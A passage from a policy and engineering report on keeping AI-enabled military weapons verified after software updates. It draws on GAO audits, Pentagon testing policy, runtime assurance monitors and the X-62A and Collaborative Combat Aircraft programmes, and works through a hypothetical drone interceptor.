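| Test AI-enabled weapons in operation (2024 manual) | Prescribed things to evaluate; the programme sets performance levels | Operational tests, including those that the director orders after a change | Binding on the programmes it covers |
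| Follow good test practice (2025 guidebooks) | No general pass mark | Recommended after updates | Advice |
| Avoid duplicate safety reviews of counter-drone weapons (2026 memorandum) | A "material change" that creates a new risk; no scale | The same | Binding order |
| Review legality (Article 36 and national rules) | Compliance with international law; no error rate | A new weapon; under the US directive, also a modification | Treaty law for parties; national policy in the United States |
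| Keep appropriate human oversight (JSP 936) | None for the time or information an operator needs | Depends on the programme's own assessment | Binding within the UK Ministry of Defence |
| Test and assure AI throughout its life (NATO principles) | Left to NATO or national certification | None specified | Political commitment |
| Assess and reduce risks (UN guiding principles, 2019) | None | None specified | Not binding |

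## How far do weapons programmes check their systems after fielding?

Directive 3000.09 requires American programmes to monitor autonomous weapons in service, but whether they do is mostly secret. The best public evidence comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Its recent audits cover AI projects, testing policy and the staffing of the Pentagon's operational test office. None is specifically about autonomous weapons, so the evidence is indirect.

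### Ten AI projects out of 300

In a review published on 14 October 2026, GAO surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ, the ten were weapons and tools for tasks such as identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Three answered "don't know" when GAO asked about continuous monitoring after deployment.

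A "don't know" answer does not establish that a project has no monitoring plan. The official may have been the wrong person to ask, because another office will run the system once it is in service. But developers have to build monitoring in. The imaginary interceptor can record which software version fired each shot only if engineers give it a log, and if the person responsible for a project knows of no plan, the design may well lack such a log. The other seven projects did not necessarily have a plan either, since their officials may have known that nobody would monitor the system.

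The four answers about requirements matter because verification compares a system with its written requirements. If the requirements do not mention monitoring, a test team has no reason to check for it and the programme has no reason to pay for it. However, "not aligned" could mean anything from a missing sentence to an outright conflict.

ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that GAO selected its cases, so its results cannot strictly be used to estimate the share among all projects. Even if GAO had drawn the ten projects at random, with three "don't knows" the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share would run from 7 to 65 per cent, or about 20 to 195 projects out of 300. Ten cases are also too few to find uncommon problems reliably. If one project in ten had a particular defect, a random sample of this size would miss it 35 per cent of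 the time.

Although the sample is small, these answers show that not every Pentagon AI project has a monitoring plan that the people running it know about. Officials have little reason to invent shortcomings in their own work. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR, in a report that KJZZ republished, that some projects were at an early stage. Most had taken at least first steps towards the tenets.

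Projects that need help can turn to the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, but in February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible-AI plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council where Pentagon organisations discuss responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

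GAO warned that if the council lapsed again, the department could not quickly resolve problems such as different readings of the guidance. Such differences are likely when guidance sets no thresholds. One programme could check its logs every hour and another once a year, and both could report continuous monitoring. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. It had carried out neither by 22 October, eight days after publication.

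### What testing policy leaves out

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), published in December, deals with weapons in general and mainly with their development. GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with four practices of leading companies:

- Testers help to write the acquisition strategy, the plan for developing and buying the weapon.
- They test in repeated rounds while the design is still changing.
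- They use digital twins (virtual copies of a system that engineers keep up to date) and digital threads (linked records of its design and test data).
- They collect feedback from users throughout.

GAO examined only binding policy, so it gave the department no credit for advice of the kind in the Pentagon's guidebooks. The policies included parts of these practices for software programmes and urgent purchases. They largely lacked them for the two routes that receive most of the money, major programmes and the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and early fielding. GAO also studied the documents of eight programmes, including new sensors for the F-22 fighter, and found no evidence that the programmes had used the practices in testing. Officials from nearly half the programmes said they had not consulted testers about the acquisition strategy.

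Pentagon policy requires every programme, whatever its acquisition route, to test cybersecurity repeatedly throughout the system's life. GAO found no similar general requirement for other aspects of performance in major or middle-tier weapons. A programme that wants to retest the interceptor's recognition model every month therefore has to set up its own routine.

A Pentagon test official proposed a broader approach to testing in a March 2023 white paper, *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum*. Testing would begin when the armed forces identify a need and continue from then on, instead of following the design as a series of separate events. GAO did not find this idea in policy or in practice. A draft Pentagon policy, which is not binding, would have developmental testing cover a weapon's entire life cycle. That would come close to what Firlej and Taeihagh wanted.

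The 2025 audit also shows why programmes should plan monitoring even at an early stage of development. Air Force testers depend on acquisition officials to obtain a contractor's data and models through the contract, and in some cases this took an extra year of negotiation. If the interceptor's contract did not entitle the government to the training pictures, old software versions and engagement logs, the test team could not compare a new model with its predecessor after fielding.

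GAO made 13 recommendations, most of them to write the four practices into department and service policies. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to MeriTalk, the rejection came from the Navy and concerned its own testing policy. The Pentagon had also agreed to related recommendations on acquisition policy in 2022 but had not implemented them by February 2025.

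GAO wanted testers to find faults while engineers could still fix them cheaply, partly so that weapons would arrive sooner. Defense Secretary Hegseth also sought to save time, but in a November 2025 memorandum he told the department to reduce test oversight and streamline testing requirements, as well as modernise its test infrastructure. GAO had already sent its draft to the Pentagon and did not assess how these orders would affect the problems it had found.

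### The cut at the operational test office

The armed services run most tests themselves. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational tests and gives Congress an independent judgement of the results. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memorandum of 27 May, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff. He also ended its contractor support within seven days. His stated reasons were that an internal review had found redundant and non-statutory work, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

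Published figures for the office's earlier size differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 82 civilians and 12 military staff. The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts. The order cut the civilian workforce by between 63 and 76 per cent, depending on the starting figure. The office has since recovered part of the loss.

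| Authorised civilian posts, from GAO | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber team is almost back to its old size, while the land-warfare team has about a quarter of its former posts. The office also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

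The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. The staff cut does not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had ended, merged or finished testing, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. By GAO's breakdown, there were about three programmes per civilian post before the cut and nearly six just after it. If the list has stayed at 173, there were about four per post in January 2026. The office also lost expertise. Staff told GAO that they had been given programmes in fields they did not know, and they pointed to gaps in electronic warfare.

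The office gives middle-tier programmes much less attention. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. Staff feared that the armed services could use the middle-tier route to avoid tests the law requires. If the interceptor's programme took that route, the office would probably not examine its tests.

GAO identified a risk from the cut but did not confirm that any weapon had reached troops with an undetected fault because of it. The lack of confirmed cases is only limited reassurance, since an office with fewer specialists will also document fewer faults.

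GAO reports that a work stoppage on a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. Without the old version's test record, testers can't tell whether a new version is worse. The Institute for Defense Analyses manages the data for the Pentagon, and GAO asked whether the department needs its own repository.

The memorandum also told the office to eliminate functions that no statute requires. Directive 3000.09, which is department policy rather than statute, still assigns the office the task of setting standards for data collection after an autonomous weapon is fielded. Hegseth did not name that task, but an office ordered to limit itself to its statutory duties has little incentive to develop such standards.

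### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth has defended this trade-off openly. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, according to Military Times. He would accept a greater chance that a weapon the department buys has faults so that troops are less likely to face an enemy without that weapon. In a January 2026 speech he applied the same reasoning to military AI, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

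The complaint about delay is justified. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the most expensive programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. A counter-drone weapon that took that long would face drones nobody had foreseen when work on it began.

A rough calculation shows how much harm delaying a system for more testing can do. Suppose 50 drones attack the base each year. An interceptor available now would stop 35 of them, while another year of testing would produce one that stops 40. Waiting lets 35 more drones through in the first year and stops five more in each later year, so the better interceptor needs seven years of use to make up for the delay. It needs longer if engineers can improve the first version while it is in use.

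The counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 turned this reasoning into an order. Officials must treat delay as a risk, and the services do not repeat a safety review without a material change. The Pentagon goes further in Project Agincourt, its plan to advance autonomous warfare, promising that performance in combat will decide which systems scale. Combat provides evidence that a test range cannot, because the enemy, the weather and the crew's exhaustion are all real. Cummings's data on self-driving crashes support the same conclusion.

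It is less clear that fewer checks would end the delay. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. Seven of the eight still on that route have technology that needs further development. GAO's 2025 audit had noted that tests often reveal problems that began with unrealistic plans. Removing a test from such a programme would get the weapon to troops sooner, but with the fault still in it.

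### What a combat record can prove

The calculation above counts only the drones that get through. It leaves out attacks on the wrong target, which can be rare but disastrous. Suppose the interceptor fires at a crewed aircraft once in 1,000 engagements on average. It then has an 82 per cent chance of completing its first 200 engagements without doing so. If commanders ordered many more interceptors because of that record and used them in 20,000 engagements, they should expect about 20 attacks on crewed aircraft.

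This assumes that somebody notices every wrong shot. In war, a drone destroyed two kilometres away may leave nothing to identify, and the crew has more urgent work than searching for the wreckage. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below p, a team needs about 3/p engagements without a reported failure if every failure is recorded, and about 3/(pd) if only a fraction d is recorded. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that means 3,000 engagements if crews report every failure and 6,000 if they report half. Without planned measurement nobody knows d, so even a very long record without reported failures cannot support a claim about any particular failure rate.

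Choosing weapons by their combat results also introduces bias. If 20 rival systems each succeed in 70 per cent of engagements, and units use each one ten times, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one will succeed nine or ten times by luck. The department would then order large numbers of a weapon that seemed to work at least 90 per cent of the time but would go on to work 70 per cent of the time. A system used on a quiet part of the front would also look better than an equally good one that faced the enemy's best pilots.

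Successes are easier to see than errors, which may favour weapons that fire too readily. If a contest ranked the two interceptor settings compared earlier by the number of attackers destroyed, the winner would be the one that fires at more friendly drones. That setting may be right for a particular base, but nobody would have weighed the friendly losses before choosing it.

These objections apply to evidence gathered without a plan and do not rule out early fielding. A programme could issue a few interceptors quickly if it decided beforehand what counts as a failure, logged each engagement with its software version, and compared the log with the flight records of friendly aircraft. Setting this up would take far less time than staging 30,000 trials. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also considers care and effectiveness compatible. He told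 Military Times that good testing helps to ensure that systems work as intended and that operators understand their limits.

The Pentagon's argument is therefore much stronger for first use than for expansion. The first interceptor protects a base that had no protection, and its faults can do only limited damage. Each additional weapon increases the harm from a fault that the early record was too short to reveal. Planned measurement matters most when the Pentagon is deciding whether to expand, and combat performance alone is a poor basis for that decision.

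### Who decides that a change is material?

How much protection the counter-drone memorandum leaves depends on who judges whether a change is material, and on what information.

How far an update changes the weapon's behaviour is a better guide to whether it needs a review than how much code it alters. Engineers might rewrite thousands of lines in the interceptor's maintenance software without affecting a single shot. They might also change one number, so that the weapon fires when the model is 85 per cent confident instead of 90, and greatly increase the danger to friendly drones. Measuring a change in behaviour requires tests, so the decision on a review should come after at least a short comparison of the two versions on the same recorded engagements.

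The memorandum restricts reviews by the armed services, so the first judgement presumably falls to the service that owns the weapon. The service will rely on the programme office, which relies on the developer to explain what has changed. The developer wants to deliver the update, and the programme office works under a secretary who has called speed of delivery the department's "organizing principle". Crews are more likely to notice odd behaviour, but they cannot see its cause. The operational test office is independent of all of them, but it has only 45 civilian posts and follows few middle-tier programmes.

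At a hearing on the Pentagon's AI work in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon complained of "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". GAO has asked Congress to make the Pentagon define which organisations handle which AI duties. The Pentagon had not done so by October 2026.

Whoever decides whether an update is material also needs to compare it with the version that was reviewed. Suppose the reviewed interceptor mistakes 0.5 per cent of friendly drones for attackers, and each of ten updates adds 0.1 percentage points. If a programme compares each update only with the one before it, no change looks material, although the error rate has tripled to 1.5 per cent after the tenth. Comparing each update with the reviewed version, and allowing an increase of up to 0.2 points, would trigger a new review at the third update.

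An independent office could set that limit when it first approves the weapon. The programme would apply it to every update, and the office would need to step in only when a version exceeded the limit or the programme wanted the limit changed. This would suit a small staff better than judging each update separately, and the people under pressure to deliver would no longer define "material".

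## How could a weapon be verified continuously?

Suppose that the imaginary drone interceptor entered service with version 4 of its recognition model. Version 4 mistakes 0.5 per cent of friendly drones for attackers and misses too many attackers at dusk, so engineers retrain it on 40,000 pictures taken at dusk to make version 5. Repeating every test could take years, but the old results may not apply to the new version. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons testers struggle to generalise from particular results. The programme therefore has to decide which old results still apply, replace those that don't, and keep checking version 5 in use.

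### Which evidence survives the update

An assurance case is a good starting point for working out which evidence an update has made out of date. Its top claim, that the interceptor is acceptably safe for defending this base, divides into narrower claims until each one rests on a test result, a proof or other concrete evidence. The Department of Defense also advises programmes to record "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, and the answers to them. If every piece of evidence carries the version number of the component it covers, then as soon as version 5 of the recognition model is released, a computer can mark everything that depends on the model as out of date.

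Leahy and colleagues see "dynamic assurance cases", which track such links after deployment, as a step towards systems that can judge whether their own verification still holds. They also imagine a system that reruns its own tests and updates its own verification, but point out that somebody would then have to verify the part that does this.

The links are reliable only if a change to one component does not affect the others. Code isolation is meant to ensure this. Engineers separate safety-critical software from the rest and develop the two separately, so that a change to non-critical software needs only limited testing. For example, the interceptor's launch code could run on its own processor. If it shared a processor with the recognition model, and version 5 of the model took twice as long to process a picture, a veto might arrive late even though nobody had changed the code that handles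 it. Isolation keeps the evidence about the launch code valid, but the recognition model is also critical and still needs thorough testing.

| Evidence for version 4 | Does it hold for version 5? | What testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the launcher cannot fire after a veto | Yes, if the launch code is identical | Compare the code and rerun the proof |
| A veto works within half a second | Probably, with a separate processor | Time 1,000 vetoes while version 5 is running |
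| Electronic block on firing at friendly identification codes | Yes | Try it a few times on the launcher |
| The camera withstands vibration and dust | Yes, for the hardware | Run version 5 on pictures recorded under vibration |
| Rate of friendly drones mistaken for attackers | No | Rerun 10,000 recordings of friendly drones |
| Rate of attackers detected | No | Rerun 5,000 simulated scenarios, then fly target drones |
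| Alarm threshold for unfamiliar pictures | No | Set the threshold again |
| Legal approval for daylight use | Only if the facts behind it still hold | Give the lawyers the new error rates |

An assurance case organises evidence well but gives a poor measure of overall confidence. If the top claim depends on 50 narrower claims, each 99 per cent certain, the chance that all are true could be as low as 50 per cent. The Department of Defense acknowledges that assessing overall confidence is difficult, especially where the case includes subjective judgements.

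### Proofs for the launch logic

Formal verification uses mathematics to examine every possible behaviour of a design instead of a sample. In one form, model checking, engineers describe the component as a finite set of conditions and a program searches all of them. The interceptor's launch logic has six operating states, a veto that is on or off, a friendly code that is present or absent, and an eight-second countdown in tenths of a second, which makes 1,920 combinations. A computer can check them all almost instantly and either confirm that no sequence leads from a veto to a shot or display one that does. Because the check is so fast, engineers can repeat it after every change to the software.

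The proof applies to the design as engineers described it. If they assumed that the veto signal always arrives, the proof does not cover a broken cable. It also cannot show whether the object in the picture is a drone, because nobody can specify exactly which arrangements of a million pixels show one. The Department of Defense therefore treats formal verification as one part of an assurance case, alongside test results. Formal verification adds little for version 5, because retraining changed only the part of the weapon that the proof does not cover.

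### Rerunning the old tests

In automated regression testing, a computer runs the old and new versions of the software on the same recordings and simulated engagements and compares the results. Using the same recordings for both versions reduces the number of tests needed. With separate trials, the team needed about 9,000 trials of each version to detect a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 per cent in the share of friendly drones misidentified. If one version is right and the other wrong on 0.7 per cent of the recordings, about 4,800 shared recordings are enough to detect the same rise.

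The comparison should cover individual cases as well as totals, because the totals can barely change while the system gets worse at recognising one type of drone. Suppose version 4 is wrong on 50 of the 10,000 recordings of friendly drones, and version 5 on 52. Version 5 corrects 30 of the old mistakes but makes 32 new ones. Twenty of the new mistakes involve one type of delivery drone, which appears in 400 recordings. Version 4 mistakes it for an attacker in 2 of those recordings, and version 5 does so in 22, or 5.5 per cent.

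Regression tests can reveal only faults that the stored cases expose. They also lose value with repeated use. If an unacceptable version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and engineers submit ten such versions in turn, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes. The test team should therefore count the attempts and reserve some recordings for the final attempt. The Department of Defense also recommends updating test data regularly as conditions and threats change.

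The simulator needs testing too. Suppose version 5 identifies attackers at dusk at an average distance of 800 metres in simulation, with a standard deviation of 40 metres. In live flights the average is the same, but the standard deviation is 150 metres. The launcher has to fire before an attacker comes within 600 metres. If the distances are normally distributed, identification comes too late in about 9 per cent of live flights and almost never in the simulator. For this reason the Department of Defense advises testers to compare the variability of simulated and live results as well as the averages. It also recommends running the weapon's actual software in the simulator where practical, and using government-owned simulators that are independent of the developer.

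*Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, recommends that the Pentagon supply common, validated simulation tools to testers and contractors. This would avoid duplicated work and give each tool more users who might find its errors. But an error they all missed would affect every programme using the tool.

The simulator needs to be validated again when the model changes. For example, version 5 may rely on the grainy texture of pictures taken in poor light, which version 4 did not use and the simulator renders too smoothly. The simulator could then give misleading results for version 5 even though it was accurate enough for version 4. Each retrained model needs at least a few live flights in the conditions where the retraining was meant to improve performance.

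### What would block the release

The programme should fix its limits before anyone sees the results. Suppose the limit for misidentifying friendly drones is 0.7 per cent, which is 0.2 percentage points above the reviewed version's rate. Version 5 was wrong on 52 of 10,000 recordings, or 0.52 per cent. The team can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 0.65 per cent, so version 5 passes. With ten mistakes in only 2,000 recordings, the observed rate would be slightly lower, at 0.5 per cent, but the team could claim only that the true rate was below 0.85 per cent, and the release would have to wait for more evidence. Applying the limit to the upper bound stops a programme from benefiting from a small test.

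The following results would also block the release:

- For any common type of friendly drone, the team cannot show that the rate of mistakes is below 2 per cent.
- The weapon fires at a crewed aircraft in any of the 5,000 scenarios.
- Detection of attackers in daylight falls by more than one percentage point.
- A veto takes longer than half a second in any trial.
- Live flights and the simulator disagree by more than an agreed amount.

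Version 5 cannot be deployed because of the delivery drone. Engineers add pictures of the drone to the training data and produce version 5.1, which makes two mistakes on 400 new recordings and passes the other tests. The programme then installs version 5.1 at five bases, where it labels passing aircraft for a month while version 4 still controls the launcher. Version 5.1 takes control of the launcher only after that month, and at first an operator approves each shot at dusk.

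This last stage follows Regan and Davidovic's recommendation in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* to deploy weapons gradually. An armed force would first field only some of a weapon's capabilities, or slowly increase the risk of the tasks the weapon performs unsupervised, while continuing to test the rest. This reduces the harm from faults that the tests missed, but a month at five bases will not reveal an error that occurs once in 10,000 engagements.

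### A monitor that can overrule the software

Runtime assurance limits the harm that undiscovered faults can do. A small, verified monitor stands between the complex software and the machine and intervenes when the machine approaches a limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a version for fast aircraft. It requires a mathematical model of how the aircraft moves, a function h that is negative when the aircraft breaks a limit, and a backup manoeuvre such as a return to level flight. The monitor repeatedly calculates where the aircraft would go if the backup manoeuvre started immediately. If x(t) is the aircraft's predicted state t seconds into that manoeuvre, and T is how far ahead the monitor looks, then:

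safety margin = the smaller of (lowest value of h(x(t)) from t = 0 to T) and (h_b(x(T)))

The function h_b is zero or positive if the aircraft ends in a condition that the backup manoeuvre can maintain safely. Suppose a jet that must stay above 1,000 metres is diving through 1,500 metres and would lose 400 metres while pulling out. It would bottom out at 1,100 metres, leaving a margin of 100 metres, provided that it ends in safe level flight. As the margin shrinks, the monitor mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands, until the manoeuvre replaces them completely at the boundary. Older monitors switch abruptly to the backup, which can ruin a manoeuvre that needed only a slight correction.

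The monitor does the same calculation whether the commands come from a person, an old neural network or a new one. Engineers can therefore replace the AI without proving the monitor correct again, as long as the model of the aircraft's flight remains accurate. This makes runtime assurance well suited to software that changes often.

The interceptor could have a monitor that locks the launcher whenever a missile's path would cross a civilian air corridor. Version 5.1 could then not fire into the corridor, however badly it misread a picture. This limit is easy to check because it consists of coordinates, but the check depends on accurate positions. If jamming makes a loitering munition's position uncertain by 300 metres, its monitor has to turn it back 300 metres before the boundary of its permitted area. A lock also cannot make the interceptor fire at an attacker it has missed.

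No similar function exists for determining whether a target is lawful. A lorry's coordinates do not show whether it carries ammunition or bread, and a sensor cannot measure the civilian harm and military advantage that a commander has to weigh. Leahy and colleagues write that engineers must translate legal and ethical expectations into requirements for specific behaviour before they can verify them, and that existing specification languages cannot express some of these properties. A second recognition model could check the first, but it would also be complex and opaque. The two models would probably share many errors if engineers trained them on the same pictures.

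Testers can still measure how a model handles difficult cases before release. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, proposes testing models on thousands of ambiguous scenes, such as a convoy of pickup trucks that either civilians or irregular fighters might drive. He works for Scale AI, a company that develops tests for AI models, so he has a commercial interest in the proposal, but the proposal is sensible. The tests would produce an error rate for such scenes, but the weapon would still be unable to recognise an unlawful attack as it happened.

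### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A recognition model assigns a label even to a picture unlike anything in its training data. Engineers can add a detector that uses the model's internal representations to measure how far each new picture is from the training pictures, and raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold. They have to set the threshold again after retraining, because version 5.1 of the model represents pictures differently from version 4.

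False alarms are a serious problem when unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose the detector flags 90 per cent of unfamiliar objects and 1 per cent of familiar ones. If 10 of 10,000 objects are unfamiliar, the crew gets nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more unfamiliar objects.

A system may also label an unfamiliar picture correctly or mislabel one that looks familiar. For example, a picture of a heron that resembles a small drone may lie well within the range of the training pictures. An enemy can try to cause the same kind of error by disguising an attacking drone as an ordinary delivery drone. Leahy and colleagues add that detectors of this kind were not designed to identify when a system's model of itself or its environment no longer matches reality.

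Even when a monitor's alarm is correct, somebody has to decide how to respond. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects weakened brakes in a car but cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid dangerous roads or stop altogether. For the interceptor, the choices might be to ask the operator, pass the target to a gun crew or hold fire. The programme has to choose among them in advance.

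### Checking the error rate in service

The Department of Defense expects future autonomous systems to need testing after acceptance, because many of the most serious failures are very rare. It recommends continuous monitoring, regular trials in realistic scenarios, and specialist teams that try to make the fielded system fail. These trials can interrupt operations, and a base with one interceptor cannot easily spare it for testing.

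The log of friendly drones suggested earlier avoids such interruptions, because the drones' identification codes give the programme an independent check on the model's labels. Suppose 30 bases each see 20 friendly drones a day. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the model should make about 21 mistakes in a week's 4,200 flights. The programme could set an alarm to go off at 35 mistakes in a week. Chance alone would trigger it about once in six years, but if the true error rate doubled, the alarm would have an 88 per cent chance of going off in the first week. As with repeated pictures of one approaching drone, a drone that passes the same base every morning should not count as seven separate tests.

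To find the cause of an alarm, investigators need more than a list of shots. For each object, the log should contain:

- the version of every component involved
- the pictures and radar data
- the model's label and confidence, and any alarm for unfamiliar input
- the operator's actions, with times
- the state of the data link
- the target's true identity, if anyone later established it, and how they did so

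The Department of Defense also recommends recording a system's internal reasoning, which can help distinguish a coding error from poor training data or a faulty sensor. It warns that the volume of data may overwhelm analysts. To limit this volume, the programme could keep full records of shots and alarms but only a random sample of routine sightings.

Thirty-five mistakes in a week, or a single shot at a crewed aircraft, would suspend version 5.1 at every base until the programme found the cause. In this example, suspension means returning to version 4 by day and requiring the operator to approve every shot at dusk. The programme must therefore keep the old version ready and test the switch back to it.

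### Missing wreckage, jammed links and secret logs

Monitoring is much harder for weapons that attack ground targets, because analysts often cannot establish what the target was. A loitering munition destroys its own camera when it strikes, and the enemy may control the place it hit. If analysts treat the weapon's own label for the target as correct, they will find no errors.

Suppose investigators can examine 100 of 1,000 strikes and find that two hit the wrong target. They can infer an overall error rate of around 2 per cent only if the other 900 strikes were similar. If not, between two and 902 of the 1,000 strikes could have hit the wrong target. The strikes that investigators can examine are unlikely to be typical, since most will be in places their own side has captured. An armed force could reduce this bias by choosing strikes at random before the results are known and assigning a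 second drone to film them.

Jamming removes data unevenly too, because weapons lose contact where the enemy resists most. If headquarters receives reports of 700 engagements with a 1 per cent error rate, but not of 300 jammed ones with a 5 per cent rate, it sees an error rate of 1 per cent when the true average is 2.2 per cent. A log stored on a reusable launcher can survive until the link returns, but one stored on a munition is destroyed when the munition explodes.

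An order to suspend a version may also fail to arrive, so each version could carry an authorisation that expires after, say, 14 days unless headquarters renews it. When the authorisation expires, requiring the operator to approve each shot would be safer than shutting the interceptor down, because an enemy could force a shutdown by jamming the link for two weeks.

Engineers need the logs to correct a model, but these records can reveal a unit's position or the range at which its sensors fail. Callahan calls for streamlined ways to get field data back to developers. A security-cleared government team could rebuild a failed engagement in the simulator and give developers the reconstruction. This would protect the secret details, but the reconstruction may leave out the feature that caused the model's error.

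### The X-62A and its successors

The best-documented military example of frequent changes to flight-critical AI is the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported 12 flights with AI pilots between 1 and 16 December 2022. After the first of these flights, Breaking Defense wrote that testers could now improve the software, reload it and fly again within hours.

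The aircraft first flew dogfights against a crewed F-16 under AI control in 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, an average of over 4,700 lines per flight. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and later flew the aircraft nose to nose, as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently, but never had to during the dogfights. This does not necessarily contradict Josh Wallin's account of test pilots who shut the software down, because Kohler's statement covers only the dogfights.

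The record shows that a team can change such software quickly and test it safely, but not that any one version was reliable. The software kept changing, and even 21 intervention-free flights of identical software would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 13 per cent of flights need an intervention.

The test conditions were also favourable. The *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for related flight tests, assumed clear weather, fixed altitude limits, two aircraft in formation, and flight plans that the team had first tried in simulation. The *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A lacked real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing*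 (2025) reported the start of an upgrade that is closing part of that gap. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* says the upgrade will let researchers test software with several types of operational sensor.

Kohler credits the safety pilots and does not mention a protective software layer. Researchers have tested such layers for the X-62A separately. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a monitor supervised a neural-network pilot in a simulation of the X-62A and steered the aircraft away from a collision. Singletary and colleagues then flight-tested their monitor in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot deliberately tried to exceed limits on acceleration, altitude and geographic area, and the monitor enforced them every time. These results are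 encouraging, but neither study flew the real aircraft with an AI pilot under the monitor.

The Air Force now wants to make rapid software replacement routine in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that accompany crewed fighters. *US Air Force's CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (Air Force Times, 2026) reports that the Air Force integrated third-party autonomy software into two prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, through a government-owned architecture. The YFQ-42A followed commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours. *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* (ExecutiveGov) reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad instructions, which its software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation,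 demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that several of these aircraft had flown in formation for the first time, using tactics for fighting beyond visual range. The Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032.

Air Force Times and ExecutiveGov report milestones but give no error rates, number of interventions or rule for retesting after a software change, although the Air Force says that data from the F-22 flight will guide further testing. A common architecture makes test tools easier to reuse, but it also lets the Air Force replace one company's autonomy software with another's, which would invalidate far more evidence than retraining a model. Three types of aircraft and four software packages would give 12 pairings to test.

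### What a usable standard would have to specify

Techniques for continuous testing exist, but the Department of Defense concedes in its guidebook that policy "does not always support" such testing and that contracts may not provide for it. A standard could make these techniques requirements that an inspector can check. The interceptor example suggests what such a standard would have to contain.

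A standard for continuous verification would need to list the events that trigger a retest. These would include any change to software, sensors or munitions that can affect a shot, a move to a new region, a new enemy tactic, and a rise in unfamiliar inputs above a set level. The standard would also need a maximum interval between tests, to catch slow changes that involve none of these events.

Error limits should cover attacks on wrong targets and missed attackers, with separate limits for important types of object. Programmes would compare each version with the one that passed the original review, and apply the limit to the upper confidence bound. A general standard could prescribe this method, and annexes could set the figures for each class of weapon, such as base-defence interceptors and loitering munitions.

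The evidence required should depend on the type of change:

| Change | Minimum evidence before release |
|---|---|
| Maintenance software, isolated from the launcher | Automated tests and a check that the isolation still holds |
| Launch or veto code | New proofs, timing tests and live trials |
| Retrained recognition model | Regression tests with fresh data, live trials in the affected conditions, and a period without control of the launcher |
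| Autonomy software from a new supplier | A full operational test of the weapon with its operators |
| New region or enemy tactic, with unchanged software | Live trials in those conditions, a new threshold for unfamiliar inputs and a legal check |

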